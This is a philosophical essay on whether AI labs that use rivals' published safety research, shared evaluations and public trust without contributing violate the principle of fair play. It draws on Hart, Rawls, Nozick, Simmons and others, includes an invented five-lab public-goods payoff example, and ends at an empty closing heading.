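# Fair Play and AI Safety: What Labs Owe When They Benefit from Safety Norms They Do Not Support

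## The principle of fair play and the safety work AI labs share

Under the principle of fair play, also called the principle of fairness, those who benefit from a just cooperative scheme owe it to its members to bear a fair share of the burdens. In such a scheme, members each accept some burden by following shared rules in order to produce a benefit. Philosophers have used the principle mainly to argue about whether citizens have a duty to obey the law. *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* (Tosi 2018) lists other uses, including accounts of state punishment and global distributive justice. The principle may also apply to AI companies, since safety work that one company pays for often helps its competitors.

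Suppose a frontier lab, a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability, uses safety methods that rival labs have published. Its customers trust its products partly because those rivals have been careful. The lab itself publishes no safety research and lets no outsider test its models. It has promised nothing and broken no law. Does it wrong anyone, and if so, whom?

### Hart's and Rawls's formulations

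The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the first concise statement of the principle in 1955. He wanted to explain how people can have obligations to one another without having promised anything, and he called the source of these obligations "mutuality of restrictions". In a passage that the philosopher A. John Simmons quotes in *The Principle of Fair Play*, Hart argues that when several people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their freedom, those who have followed the rules when required have "a right to a similar submission" from those who benefited. The rules may give officials the power to enforce them, but on Hart's account people owe their obedience to the other cooperating members.

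John Rawls, the American political philosopher, built on this with a fuller definition in a 1964 essay, which Simmons also quotes. Rawls holds that a person who has accepted the benefits of a scheme that meets four conditions has a duty to do their part and "not to take advantage of the free benefits by not cooperating". Hart required only that the person benefit. Rawls's requirement that they accept the benefits is narrower, and it avoids Robert Nozick's later objection to Hart that a group could place people under an obligation by giving them things they never asked for.

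Rawls's first condition is that the scheme be mutually beneficial and just. Mutual benefit is easy to grant, since otherwise a group could demand contributions to something that left people worse off. Justice is more contested, and Simmons finds hardly any argument for it in Rawls. He thinks that considerations of fair play keep their intuitive force even inside a criminal conspiracy. The best defence he can construct is that nobody should have to carry a full share of the burdens while getting less than a full share of the benefits. But this excuses only the members who get less than their share, not those who do well out of an unjust scheme. Simmons therefore suggests a proportional reading, on which people who get a small share of the benefits owe a small share of the burdens. A small AI developer that gained little from the larger labs' safety work would then owe little, though still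 something.

Tosi answers the point about criminals by comparing fair play with consent. If a hired killer takes the money and then refuses to kill, it is unclear whether the client has any moral complaint. Either the agreement created no duty, or it created one that the duty not to murder easily outweighs. Nobody concludes from this that consent is a defective principle, and defenders of fair play can likewise say that a criminal scheme creates either no duty or one that is outweighed. Tosi adds that most defenders require only that a scheme be reasonably just and its burdens reasonably well shared.

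Rawls also supposes that the advantages arise only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates. Simmons thinks this condition is unnecessary. If a community bans evening lawn-watering to preserve water pressure, but the pressure would hold even if half the residents watered, the rule is inefficient. A resident who waters while the neighbours refrain still takes advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) likewise summarises the principle as holding that a free rider acts wrongly even when the shirking does not directly threaten the scheme. Simmons seems to be right, and the disagreement matters a good deal for AI because safety research is useful even if only some labs publish it. Rawls's condition, read strictly, would put much of that work outside the principle.

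Cooperation must also require each member to make a sacrifice, or at least to accept some restriction of liberty. Tosi explains that if the members bear no such burden, a beneficiary owes them no debt of fairness, and someone who gives nothing back is at worst ungrateful. A lab that would have published a safety paper anyway, because the paper attracts customers and recruits, has a weaker claim on its rivals than one that gave up sales or engineers' time to produce one.

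The last condition is that a member who knows the others will carry on can, up to a point, stop contributing and still share in the benefits. This makes free riding possible. To free ride is to benefit from a scheme without bearing one's share of the burden that others carry to sustain it. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) takes the term from trade unions, whose members apply it to fellow workers who enjoy the higher wages and shorter hours but pay no dues.

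Simmons and Tosi disagree about whether a scheme also needs rules. Hart mentions rules, but Simmons asks why an enterprise that divided its burdens fairly without preset rules should not count. Tosi thinks rules are necessary because they determine what each person owes, and applies this to a well that some villagers have dug and maintained. A latecomer who draws water may owe the villagers compensation for using their property, but breaches no duty of fair play unless the rules let newcomers join by taking on a share of the work. On Tosi's view, a lab that uses its rivals' safety work owes them nothing under the principle of fair play until some rule covers labs in its position, whereas on Simmons's view a recognisably fair division of the work could be enough to create a duty.

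### A duty to the other members

If the lab in the opening example has a duty of fair play, it owes that duty to the labs that bore the burdens. It may also owe the public safe products, but on other grounds. *Justice as Fairness* describes fair play as a "special" duty, one that depends on the parties' earlier choices, in this case to engage in a common practice and knowingly accept its benefits. The duty is also prima facie, meaning that weightier considerations can override it.

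A duty of fair play does not require a promise. Tosi illustrates this with a train system that has ticket machines but no barriers, where a passenger walks past the machines and boards without paying. Another philosopher, Jiafeng Zhu, argues that boarding amounts to tacit consent to pay, much as ordering a meal does. Tosi finds this implausible because the passenger could hardly give a clearer sign of *not* agreeing to pay, short of announcing the plan aloud. Yet the passenger still seems to owe the fare. Fair play explains why, since the other riders' payments keep the train running. So a lab that never signed anything can fully answer the charge of breaking a promise by saying so, but this does not answer a complaint of unfairness. A lab that did sign could have both a duty to keep its promise and a separate duty of fair play.

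Rawls adds that people cannot in general escape the duty of fair play by declaring a practice unjust only when their own turn comes to comply. Someone who rejects the practice should say so in advance and, as far as possible, avoid taking part in it or enjoying its benefits. A lab that thinks its rivals' testing standards are badly designed can therefore honourably refuse to follow them, but it should have objected early, and it cannot keep relying on the test results to reassure its customers.

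Gratitude also differs from fair play. Tosi accepts Ronald Dworkin's example of a person who enjoys a street musician's playing and walks on without paying, which may be selfish but violates no obligation. Some critics think the same is true of benefits from cooperative schemes. Daniel McDermott compares them to gifts, which would stop being gifts if the recipient had to pay for them. Tosi replies that gift-giving has no rule of repayment, whereas a cooperative scheme has rules about who bears which burdens. So a lab that warmly credits a rival's method in a footnote may have shown gratitude without doing its share. Tosi would say the same of a lab that substituted something of its own choosing, such as a donation to a university, for the contribution the scheme's rules required. Tosi thinks the beneficiary of a scheme is in a similar position to a party to a contract, who cannot substitute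 something else of equal value without asking.

### Three shared safety goods

Free riding is easiest when the benefit is a public good, which is hard to stop others from enjoying (non-excludable) and is not diminished by one person's use (non-rivalrous). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight, which shines for neighbours whether or not they paid for it. Three things that AI developers share are close to being public goods, to different degrees.

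Published safety research is the clearest case. Suppose a lab publishes a method for training a model to refuse requests for help with making poisons. Any other lab can read the paper and copy the method without making it less available to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts scientific ideas as public goods for this reason, except where a patent protects them.

Evaluation infrastructure consists of the tests, software, evaluators and reporting channels that people use to find out whether an AI model is dangerous. One example is a set of tasks, free to download, that measures how well a model can break into computer networks. Any number of labs can use these files at once, as they can with published research, but an evaluator who spends a week on one lab's model cannot spend that week on another's.

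Public trust in AI developers is the least tangible of the three. A hospital may buy its first AI system because similar systems elsewhere have caused no accidents, and it may buy from a lab that had nothing to do with that record. Careful labs have no practical way to keep this trust to themselves. A lab does not use up trust by benefiting from it, but it can damage trust for everyone by causing an accident.

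The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two ways of contributing to public goods, and both apply to labs. A lab can give up resources, such as by assigning engineers to write and release a test, or it can exercise restraint, such as by delaying a product that it has not finished checking. Below, a contributor is a lab that bears a real share of the burden in either way, and a non-contributor is one that does not, regardless of what either has signed.

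### An invented example with five labs

An invented example shows the incentive to stay out. Each of five labs can contribute either 20 units of money to shared safety work or nothing. Each unit contributed is worth 0.4 units to every lab, whether or not it contributed. A unit therefore produces 2 units of benefit in total, but the lab that paid for it gets only 0.4.

If all five labs contribute 20, the pool is 100 and each lab receives 40, for a net gain of 20. If one stays out, the pool falls to 80 and each lab receives 32. The lab that stayed out nets the full 32, while the other four net 12 each.

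| Labs that contribute | Net result for each contributor | Net result for each lab that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | – |
| 4 | 12 | 32 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | −4 | 16 |
| 1 | −12 | 8 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A lab does better by staying out, whatever the others do. If *k* other labs contribute, a lab that stays out nets 8*k*, and a lab that joins them nets 8(*k* + 1) − 20, or 8*k* − 12, which is always 12 less. All five labs can work this out, but if they all stay out, each ends with 0 instead of the 20 it would have had if all five had contributed. This is a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The table also bears on Rawls's requirement of near-universal cooperation, because in this example three contributors out of five are enough to leave the contributors better off.

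Economists have run many experiments of this form, and real people do not simply follow the incentive. CORE Econ's *Experiment 1 Public goods game*, a classroom version, has the same return of 0.4 per token and the same stake of 20 tokens per student. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of public goods, total contributions across such studies are typically 40% to 60% of the amount that would be best for the group. They fall as the game repeats and rise when players can talk face to face. The typical players are university students with small sums at stake, so the figures are a poor guide to what companies with billions in revenue would do.

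Staying out is not wrong merely because a lab gains by it. A price-fixing ring could have the same payoffs as the table, and a firm that left the ring to charge its customers less would do nothing wrong. There is also no free riding in the bottom row, where all five labs follow the same incentive and none contributes, because no lab takes advantage of another's sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the free rider problem uses cases like this to raise a disturbing possibility, that a group could bring about a catastrophe for all its members without any of them treating another unfairly.

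The four contributors' grounds for complaint in the second row are also not straightforward. Without the fifth lab, they would have a pool of 80 and net 12 each, the same as when it exists and free rides, so its presence leaves them no worse off. According to the same entry, such apparently harmless free riding is usually considered wrong because the free rider unfairly claims a privilege while relying on others not to claim it too. The fifth lab can get its 32 only because the other four did not reason as it did. The example leaves out competition, however. A real lab might spend the 20 it saved on overtaking its rivals, who could then complain of harm as well as unfairness.

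### Whether a company can have such a duty

All this assumes that a company can have obligations to others and be owed them in return. *Justice as Fairness* allows for this, since Rawls says that for questions of justice it makes no difference whether the parties are individuals, associations or nations. Philip Pettit, in *The Conversable Responsible Corporation*, argues that corporations are agents in a straightforward sense, unlike unorganised groups. The idea is plausible because a company has procedures for deciding what to do, it can keep to a policy after the people who wrote it have left, and other companies rely on its word. Peter French went further in 1979 and called corporations full moral persons, with the rights and duties that go with that status.

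The doubters hold that only human beings can bear moral responsibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* traces the dispute to a deeper one over whether facts about individuals can, in principle, explain everything that groups do. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued against French that an act belongs to whoever originates it in their own body, and that a corporation has no body. Others place the responsibility with a company's leaders.

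If the doubters are right, the question about the non-contributing lab becomes one about the executives and directors who decide what it publishes and whether outsiders may test its models. Because fair play binds those who benefit, the argument would also have to show that these particular people gained from the rival labs' work. That is easy to show for a founder with a large shareholding, but harder for a salaried safety manager, who may have argued for publishing and lost.

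## Why sceptics say unrequested benefits create no duty

A sceptic can grant that companies have duties to one another and still deny that a lab owes its rivals anything just because it gains from what they do. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He held that a group has only the rights that its members already had and transferred to it. Fair play looks like an exception, because people who set up a scheme together seem to acquire a claim on its beneficiaries that none of them had alone. If they could also enforce that claim, a government would no longer need everyone's consent.

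### Nozick's public address case

Imagine that you live in a neighbourhood with 364 other adults. Some of them find a public address system and decide to entertain everyone with it. They post a list that assigns each adult, including you, one day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. People can easily swap days. For 138 days nobody misses their turn, and you sometimes open your window to enjoy the music or laugh at a story. When your day arrives, do you have to give it up?

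Nozick thinks you surely have no duty to give a day in return. You may have known all along that a year of other people's broadcasts was not worth a day of your time. He also asks whether you must take a turn sweeping the street if a different neighbour sweeps it each day, even though you do not much care about clean streets. Must you imagine dirt as you walk along, so as not to benefit? He asks too whether, if your neighbours took turns reading philosophy on the radio, you would have to keep the radio off unless you were willing to spend a day reading.

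These cases combine several objections, one of which is about benefits that arrive whether or not you want them. Nozick argues that nobody may throw a book into your house and then take money from you to pay for it, even if you have nothing better to spend the money on. The demand for payment is even weaker if the thrower also gains, say because throwing books is good exercise. A group has no more right than an individual to take payment this way.

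Nozick also suggests that defenders of fair play should at least require the benefit to outweigh the burden of doing one's share, but he thinks this condition is stricter than it sounds. If you enjoy the broadcasts but would prefer one day's hiking to a whole year of them, they are not worth giving up the day. The condition holds only if there is nothing you would rather do with that day than hear the broadcasts for a year. Even then, Nozick doubts that the neighbour who gains least should have to give as much as those who treasure the broadcasts. A neighbour might also want a different scheme, such as readings from the Talmud instead of philosophy, and might refuse to help because helping would entrench the existing one.

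The boldest objection is that even a benefit you choose to take does not bind you unless you agreed to give something in return. Nozick's closest case is the radio readings, since you have to switch the radio on, but there he asks a rhetorical question instead of giving an argument. Simmons reads him as holding that people in these situations are never bound without consent. Nozick's final conclusion is narrower. He allows that someone might repair the principle, but thinks the repaired version would be too complicated to justify forcing people to comply, so their consent would still be needed. The train passenger seems to owe a fare without having agreed to pay it, which is a good reason to reject the boldest objection.

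### The newcomer's case

Suppose three established AI labs publish methods for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They announce that every frontier lab should run such tests and publish what it learns. A fourth lab opens a year later, downloads the methods and contributes nothing in return.

The announcement resembles the neighbours' list because the three labs assigned a task to a fourth lab that did not yet exist. A sceptic will ask how this could give them a claim on it. If one lab cannot bill a newcomer for a paper it never ordered, three labs cannot do so by acting together. Otherwise the first labs in the industry could burden all later ones by choosing what to release and which norms to declare. I think this is a serious worry about any norm that incumbents write, because they could choose norms that are easy for them to follow but hard for newcomers.

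The comparison is inexact, however, because the neighbour hears the broadcasts just by living on the street, whereas the fourth lab had to find the methods and assign engineers to adapt them. Published research is therefore more like the radio readings than the thrown book. This difference would matter a lot to Simmons, who ties the duty to accepting a benefit. Public trust is closer to the swept street, because a lab can hardly sell its products without relying on it.

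### Smaller shares for those who gain less

Several of Nozick's cases depend on everyone owing a full day. On Simmons's proportional reading, someone who gained little might owe only an hour of broadcasting, while an enthusiast might owe a day and a half. *Political Obligations and Public Goods* (Taylor 2021) takes this approach further. Defenders of fair play have usually answered Nozick by restricting the principle to benefits that people accept, or to goods that everyone needs for an acceptable life. Taylor argues that neither restriction is needed for the cases of the hiker and the neighbour who wants a different scheme, provided that the scheme shares its burdens fairly.

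For goods that justice does not require, such as parks, Taylor thinks each person's costs should be in proportion to their benefit. These costs include what the person could have gained by using the contribution in another way. In his example, Joan and Roberta each get 10 units of benefit from public broadcasting and pay 5 units in tax, but Roberta could have spent her 5 on hiking equipment and gained 20. Because that lost opportunity counts as a cost, she bears far more than Joan, so charging them equally is unfair to her and she does not owe the full 5. Taylor adds that only sincere, rational and informed preferences count, so Roberta could not avoid the tax by pretending to dislike the broadcasts. Nobody could measure such costs exactly, but he thinks rough estimates would be enough, as when a government exempts people without cars from a road tax.

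This helps a small lab that gains little from shared safety work, but it could also, awkwardly, reduce what a large lab owes. In the earlier five-lab example, each lab contributed 20 units and received 40. Suppose one of them could instead turn its 20 into 60 by buying more computing power. On Taylor's version, it would owe less than the others, and perhaps nothing. The labs racing hardest may well have the most profitable uses for their money, in which case they would owe least.

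Taylor sees a related problem with rich people, who can buy private substitutes for public goods and so benefit less from them. He replies that the rule assumes a just distribution of private wealth. A similar reply for labs would be to leave out any profit that a lab could make only because others were doing the safety work. That seems right, since a lab should not be able to use the rewards of free riding as an excuse for not contributing. But someone would have to decide which profits to leave out, and the labs would disagree.

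Taylor also limits the principle to public goods. This excludes the book, which the giver could have kept. But Taylor leaves room for the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti's extension of the principle to what she calls socialised goods, which suppliers could restrict to paying customers but which people have good reason to make available to all. Policing is an example, since a purely private system would leave the poor less safe. Safety research seems to be another. A lab can keep a method secret or sell licences to use it, but if careful labs sold their methods, the labs least interested in safety would be the most likely to go without them, and the public would bear much of the risk.

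None of this answers the objection "I never asked for the book." Taylor acknowledges that Nozick's objection applies even when the recipient has no better use for the money, but he sets it aside because it also affects more restrictive versions of the principle. A fair price removes the complaint that the share costs too much but leaves open why someone who merely received a benefit should pay anything.

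### Competition between labs

Nozick's neighbours have no reason to want each other to fail, but labs compete for customers, staff and investment. A firm that uses its rivals' published work to make a better product is doing what markets are supposed to encourage, and customers gain when good methods spread. On this view, labs are not partners in a joint enterprise, and a lab that wants to be paid for its research should sell it.

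In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, Joseph Heath (2007) accepts much of this. Nobody wants a petrol station owner to hold back from cutting prices because they would dislike it if the station across the street did the same. Competition is hard on competitors, but Heath thinks societies put up with it because it benefits everyone else. So firms may compete hard, but only in ways consistent with those benefits.

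Rauterberg (2016) compares Heath's view with the two standard theories of business ethics. Under shareholder theory, managers should serve the firm's owners within the law, while under stakeholder theory they should balance the interests of everyone the firm affects. Heath is closer to shareholder theory, but he adds that managers may not serve the owners by exploiting market failures. A market failure occurs when a market allocates resources badly, so that someone could be made better off without making anyone else worse off.

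Heath uses sport to illustrate the limits of competition. In the film *Chariots of Fire*, a group of British university runners have an unspoken norm against training too much. The most talented runner will win whether they all train hard or none of them does, so hard training seems a waste of effort. An outsider trains hard anyway, despite their disapproval, and wins. Heath observes that we sympathise with the outsider. Taking steroids also forces rivals to keep up, but it damages athletes' health, so a ban on steroids makes the competition better.

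The same test is useful for norms that labs announce. If the established labs agreed not to hire each other's engineers or undercut each other's prices, a newcomer that ignored the agreement would be like the outsider in the film, and the established labs could not justly complain. A norm of testing models for dangerous abilities before release is more like the ban on steroids. A lab that skips the tests gains time by putting other people at risk, and it puts pressure on its rivals to skip them too.

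Heath's rule less clearly covers a lab that runs the tests but contributes nothing to the research behind them. He mentions three main kinds of market failure that firms exploit: market power, differences in information between buyers and sellers, and externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on outsiders. He does not discuss public goods by name, but he says that markets put too few resources into goods with positive externalities. CORE Econ likewise treats research that benefits other firms as a case for subsidies. Markets will therefore tend to produce too little shared safety research.

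But a lab does not make this problem worse by reading a paper. Heath tells managers to ask whether a strategy lowers the firm's costs or just moves them onto someone else. Copying a published test lowers them, since reinventing it would be a waste. The problem is that nobody has paid for some of the research, and a rule against exploiting market failures does not obviously require a firm to supply it. So the objection from competition largely succeeds where a lab only uses what its rivals have published.

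It fails for a lab that cuts corners, for example by releasing an untested model to save time, because Heath includes threats to safety among the costs that firms push onto others. It also fails for a careless lab that benefits from a reputation for safety earned by others, if customers cannot tell the difference. In Heath's example, paprika makers in Hungary in 1994 ground old paint, much of it containing lead, into their product to improve its colour. Buyers could not see the lead, and other makers had to do the same to keep up. Officials eventually had all the paprika in the country taken off the shelves and destroyed. An accident at one careless lab could similarly drive customers away from careful labs.

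Heath also thinks it wrong for firms to lobby against rules that would correct a market failure, as American carmakers did when they opposed mandatory seat belts. On his view, a lab that declines to share its research but supports a sensible testing law is in a better position than one that also opposes the law. According to Mejia and Mass, Heath's 2023 book extends his approach from managers to every economic actor, which would include a lab's investors.

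In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue (2024) object that Heath asks too much, because managers in real markets rarely know enough to tell what efficiency requires. They argue that he would ask too little if he asked only for deals that benefit both sides. They propose that market participants should make mutually beneficial deals without discriminating and not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. A lab could apply this rule without working out how much safety research the industry should produce. But the rule has even less to do with free riding than Heath's, since a lab can keep its research private without causing any foreseeable harm.

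On either version, the main concern is with customers and the public, and the benefit to careful rivals is incidental. Heath gives good reasons to think that competition does not excuse everything, but he does not show that a lab owes its competitors a share of their safety costs.

### Rules for newcomers

Competition does not rule out such a duty, however, because opponents in a game owe it to each other to follow the rules. Tosi uses basketball to show how limited this duty is: two school teams can play fair even if one school is in an unfairly rich district, but not if one team has to shoot at a smaller hoop. On his interpretation, fair play governs dealings between the people who submit to a scheme's rules and those who benefit from their submission. It is not a general requirement to even out burdens and benefits.

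This reading answers one of Nozick's broader worries. People constantly benefit from language, institutions and ideas that others created, and Nozick feared that society might treat this as a debt it could collect whenever it liked. Tosi can reply that there is no such debt, because no scheme has rules setting terms for these benefits. A lab likewise would not owe something to everyone whose work it had ever used.

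This answer requires accepting that some free riding does not violate fair play. Tosi gives the example of someone who listens to public radio for years and never donates. He agrees that this is free riding and that it may be wrong for some other reason, but it does not violate fair play because the station has no rule that listeners must contribute. Tosi compares a scheme's rules to an open offer, in which anyone who takes the benefits also takes on the burdens attached to them. A lab that uses a paper released without conditions is in much the same position as the radio listener, because the paper comes with no burdens attached.

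The three labs in the example announced a norm, but Nozick's neighbours also posted a list, so announcing a rule is not enough to create a duty. Tosi does not reply to Nozick in detail, but points out that people cannot fairly be required to give more to a scheme than they get from it. On his account, the rules must also be reasonably fair, and people must be able to find out about them. If the three labs chose a testing standard that only a very large company could afford, the rules would be unfair to the fourth lab, like making one player shoot at a smaller hoop. Nozick is right that the three labs could not place the fourth under an obligation just by publishing papers and declaring a norm.

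The neighbour who wants the Talmud readings raises a harder problem, because a lab may sincerely think its rivals' norms are misguided. Tosi discusses a similar case from the philosopher Michael Huemer. A lifeboat is taking on water, and most of the passengers ask a man called Bob for a plan. Bob tells everyone to bail, pray to Poseidon, whip themselves with belts and pay $50 to Sally, who helped him get elected. Huemer thinks fairness requires the passengers only to bail.

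Tosi replies that to get others to cooperate, people often have to accept rules they think pointless. Suppose the passengers on the boat will each follow the others' rules only if assured that the others will follow theirs. If they were bound only by rules that worked, none of them could give that assurance, and the boat would sink. Tosi judges the rules by whether they work as a whole. A lab that skipped every test it considered useless could hardly expect its rivals to keep running the ones it valued.

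This reply is convincing against a lab that helped to negotiate the rules and then follows only the ones it likes, but less so against a newcomer. The passengers discussed what to do before Bob announced his plan, whereas Nozick's dissenter complains that the neighbours ignored the alternative proposal. A lab that had no chance to influence the norms has a better reason to withhold its cooperation than one that argued its case and lost.

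## The view that a lab owes only for benefits it accepts

If the principle of fair play binds only people who accept a benefit, nobody owes anything for the book that Nozick's thrower tosses into the house. Rawls made acceptance a condition in 1964, and Simmons worked out what acceptance involves in 1979. Suppose a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with an experimental drug that makes you stronger and more intelligent. You have benefited, but it would be a misuse of language to say that you accepted the benefit. Philosophers call the version of the principle that requires acceptance voluntarist, because people acquire the duty only by choosing to do something, even if they never promise anything. The political theorist Klosko writes in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response* (2025) that the main controversy about fair play has always been whether it requires acceptance.

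### Jones and the well

In Simmons's best-known example, the tap water in Nozick's neighbourhood has turned yellow and tastes bad. Most residents vote to dig a public well, which the neighbourhood will pay for and maintain. One resident, Jones, angrily says that nothing could make him consent to such a ridiculous scheme, and he contributes nothing. Once the well is working, he becomes envious and goes there every night to take home water for the next day, knowing that nobody will miss it.

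Simmons thinks Jones clearly owes a share of the work. Unlike the latecomer in Tosi's well example, Jones belonged to the group that the plan covered from the start. Jones's case also shows that someone can become a participant without consenting, since he explicitly refused to agree but became a participant by taking the water. This is a reply to a follower of Nozick who suspects that fair play is only consent under another name. The critic argues that the principle would be outrageous if it bound everyone who happened to benefit, so it must bind only participants, and that people become participants by agreeing to take part.

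Simmons recognises two ways of accepting a benefit. A person can try to get it and succeed, as Jones did, or can take it "willingly and knowingly". Which of the two matters depends on how the benefit reaches people. Readily available benefits are easy to avoid, so people who have them have normally sought them out. The well water is a benefit of this kind, as live entertainment would be if Nozick's neighbours had put it on in a rented hall. Open benefits, like broadcasts that come in through the window, reach people unless they go to considerable inconvenience to avoid them. The police provide both kinds. Their patrols are an open benefit to everyone in the area, but a resident who asks them to watch the house during a holiday has sought out a readily available one.

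People can also accept an open benefit, but only if they take it willingly and knowingly. To take it willingly, they must not regard it as forced on them or think the burden outweighs the benefit. To take it knowingly, they must understand that it comes from a cooperative scheme. The philosopher Song (2023), in *Fairness, Benefits, and Voluntary Acceptance*, reduces the first condition to whether a person wants the good given the burden that comes with it.

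Simmons argues that a person can enjoy a benefit without owing anything for it. He describes a tenant, Willie, whose neighbours share the gardening that keeps their area beautiful. Willie enjoys the result, but he values his free time more and would rather live somewhere ugly than join in. Simmons admits that the neighbours would call Willie a free rider, but thinks they would be wrong. He compares Willie with Sam, a salesman who works in the neighbourhood all day and enjoys it just as much. It would be laughable to demand that Sam help with the gardening, and Simmons sees no important difference between the two men. A chip manufacturer also profits when the public trusts AI, and few people would say that it owes the careful labs a share of their testing costs. By the same reasoning, a lab that would rather lose the public's trust than pay to maintain it owes the careful labs nothing.

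### Whether citizens accept what states provide

Simmons developed these conditions to test whether fair play could explain a duty to obey the law, and concluded that it could not. The main benefits of government, such as the rule of law and military protection, are open. Many citizens barely notice them, and many others think they aren't worth the taxes or military service they require. Even citizens who value these benefits tend to think they bought them from the government with their taxes, rather than received them through one another's cooperation. Fair play therefore gives a duty to obey the law to "only a very few citizens in a very few actual states" at best, and more likely to nobody.

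Richard Dagger, another defender of fair play, thinks Simmons draws the line between receiving and accepting benefits too sharply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dagger agrees that passively receiving a benefit does not make someone a participant. But he thinks many people actively take part in a cooperative practice without fully realizing that they are taking on an obligation, and that they are bound as well. A lab whose engineers use shared tests and attend safety workshops could be in this position even if nobody there had thought about what it owed.

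Song (2012), in *Acceptance, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, keeps Simmons's conditions but argues that most citizens meet them. He thinks acceptance explains why people seldom disagree about whether someone like Jones has an obligation, but often disagree about whether people who receive public goods do. Jones would not have the water if he had not wanted it, whereas people receive national defence whether or not they want it. If receiving a benefit were enough to create an obligation, this difference should not matter.

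On knowledge, Song replies that citizens may think little about where their security comes from, but they can hardly suppose that no one provides it. He also denies that ignorance excuses people when it is their own fault. In his later paper, Song imagines a woman who notices that crime has fallen and suspects that her neighbours have started a night patrol. She is obliged to join it even though she carefully avoids reading the notices they leave on her door, for fear that knowing about the patrol would create that obligation.

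Song cites surveys to show that citizens accept these benefits willingly. In one American study, more than 95% of respondents agreed that their form of government was still the best for them. In the General Social Survey, which has questioned Americans since 1972, 95.7% of respondents up to 2006 called voting at least somewhat important, and 95.1% said the same of jury service. Song concedes that about 5% of people seem to lack these attitudes and so have no duty of this kind. He also concedes that supporting a system is not quite the same as accepting its goods, since someone might support it only because the alternatives are worse. But he finds it hard to believe that people could take pride in a system and care about their responsibilities within it while rejecting what it provides.

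The surveys show that Simmons was too pessimistic about how citizens regard their states, but they do not show that citizens accept the benefits of government. Song cites no survey question about whether those benefits are worth the burdens that come with them. Willie could sincerely have told a pollster that he was proud of his neighbourhood and thought gardening important.

### People who deny accepting a benefit

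Acceptance is partly a state of mind, so people may try to escape the duty by saying they do not want the benefit. Klosko tests this in an earlier article, *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, with a group whose members promise to donate organs to one another when needed. Beth will die without a new kidney. She refuses the group's offer of one, but doctors sedate her and perform the transplant anyway. She owes the group nothing. In a second version, Beth wants the kidney and knows that the doctors will operate whatever she says, and she refuses only to avoid the obligation. In this case she owes the group her share, because she intended all along to receive the kidney.

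Someone who refuses a kidney normally goes without one, so there is seldom reason to doubt that the refusal is sincere. But people who refuse a public good lose nothing by it, because they receive the good anyway. Everyone who benefits from national defence is therefore in much the same position as the second Beth. Klosko thinks a refusal should count only if it is sincere and has good reasons behind it. His "alternative test" is to consider how the person would manage if refusing the benefit really did stop it. A devout pacifist who would face an invasion rather than have soldiers fight it off might pass, but a man who says he could defend himself with his own pistol would not.

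Klosko does not think sincerity is enough, because people can come to believe whatever suits them. Renzo (2013), in *Fairness, self-deception and political obligation*, gives the example of Anna, whose government adds an antidote to the water during an epidemic and asks everyone to pay for it. Anna knows she will get the antidote whether or not she pays. Because she does not want to pay, she dwells on her strong immune system and on the few people who doubt that the virus is dangerous, until she sincerely believes she does not need the antidote. Renzo thinks she still has a duty to pay, because her wish to free ride produced the belief. He tests whether a refusal is genuine by asking whether the person would still refuse without that bias. Since this is usually impossible to know, he asks people who refuse essential public goods to give plausible reasons. If they cannot, others may treat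 them as if they had the duty, even though some of them may not have it.

Song replies that the acceptance view can handle most such cases by treating this kind of ignorance or irrationality as the person's own fault. He also thinks the opposing examples seem persuasive only because they leave out why the person refuses. Garrett Cullity describes a fisherman who will not help the others clean up their polluted lake, and most readers think he is being unfair. Song changes the story so that the only working water filter comes from the stomachs of cows, which the villagers must slaughter once a month. A vegetarian who sincerely prefers to drink the dirty water does not seem unfair for staying at home.

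Song is right about the vegetarian, but Klosko and Renzo have the better argument about who should have to explain themselves. The vegetarian can say what she would drink if the filter disappeared, and it is reasonable to expect anyone else who claims not to want a public good they are using to say what they would do without it.

### Which shared safety goods labs accept

Published research is readily available. If a lab trains its model with a method from a rival's paper, it has accepted the benefit in the first of Simmons's two ways, by going to get it. It cannot object, as Willie does, that it would have to give too much in return, because it could have left the paper alone.

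That does not yet show that the lab owes anything. Simmons's conditions concern the benefits of cooperative schemes, and a paper by one lab acting alone may not be part of any scheme. Simmons suggests that a person who takes even readily available benefits may need to know that they come from cooperation. A lab that copies a method from a single paper has accepted the method, but to owe a share it would also have to know that other labs publish such work as part of a common practice under which it is expected to do the same.

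Some benefits of evaluation infrastructure are readily available, and others are open, meaning that labs receive them whether or not they seek them. A lab accepts a readily available benefit when it downloads a shared set of tests or signs up for warnings about newly discovered flaws. For an open benefit, suppose outside evaluators find that one lab's model can help criminals break into hospital networks, and that lab fixes it before anyone is hurt. Every lab gains from the absence of a scandal, including labs that have never heard of the evaluators, but a lab does not accept that benefit merely by staying in business.

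Public trust is the clearest open benefit, because a lab could avoid it only by leaving the market. A lab therefore owes for public trust only if it takes that trust willingly and knows that other labs' efforts help maintain it.

Labs meet the knowledge condition much more easily than citizens do. A frontier lab employs researchers who read its rivals' papers, as well as lawyers and policy staff who follow what other companies have promised, so it cannot plausibly claim that it barely noticed the benefit. It also cannot claim to have bought the benefit, as taxpayers can, because it pays its rivals nothing for their caution. If its managers told staff not to read about other labs' safety work, they would be acting like the woman who ignored the notices on her door.

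Another reason Simmons doubted that states are cooperative schemes is that their citizens have no common plan or purpose. Competing labs may be even less likely to have one. Song, however, thinks fair play requires much less than a spirit of shared sacrifice, since even opponents in a tennis match can treat each other unfairly. In another of his examples, which is close to the case of AI labs, fierce competitors in the computer industry form trade organisations that lobby for all of them and create shared standards. A company that willingly and knowingly accepts the benefits of such an organisation acts unfairly if it does not take part. Song is more convincing than Simmons here, because companies can carry out a common plan without liking one another.

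### What would show that a lab accepts public trust

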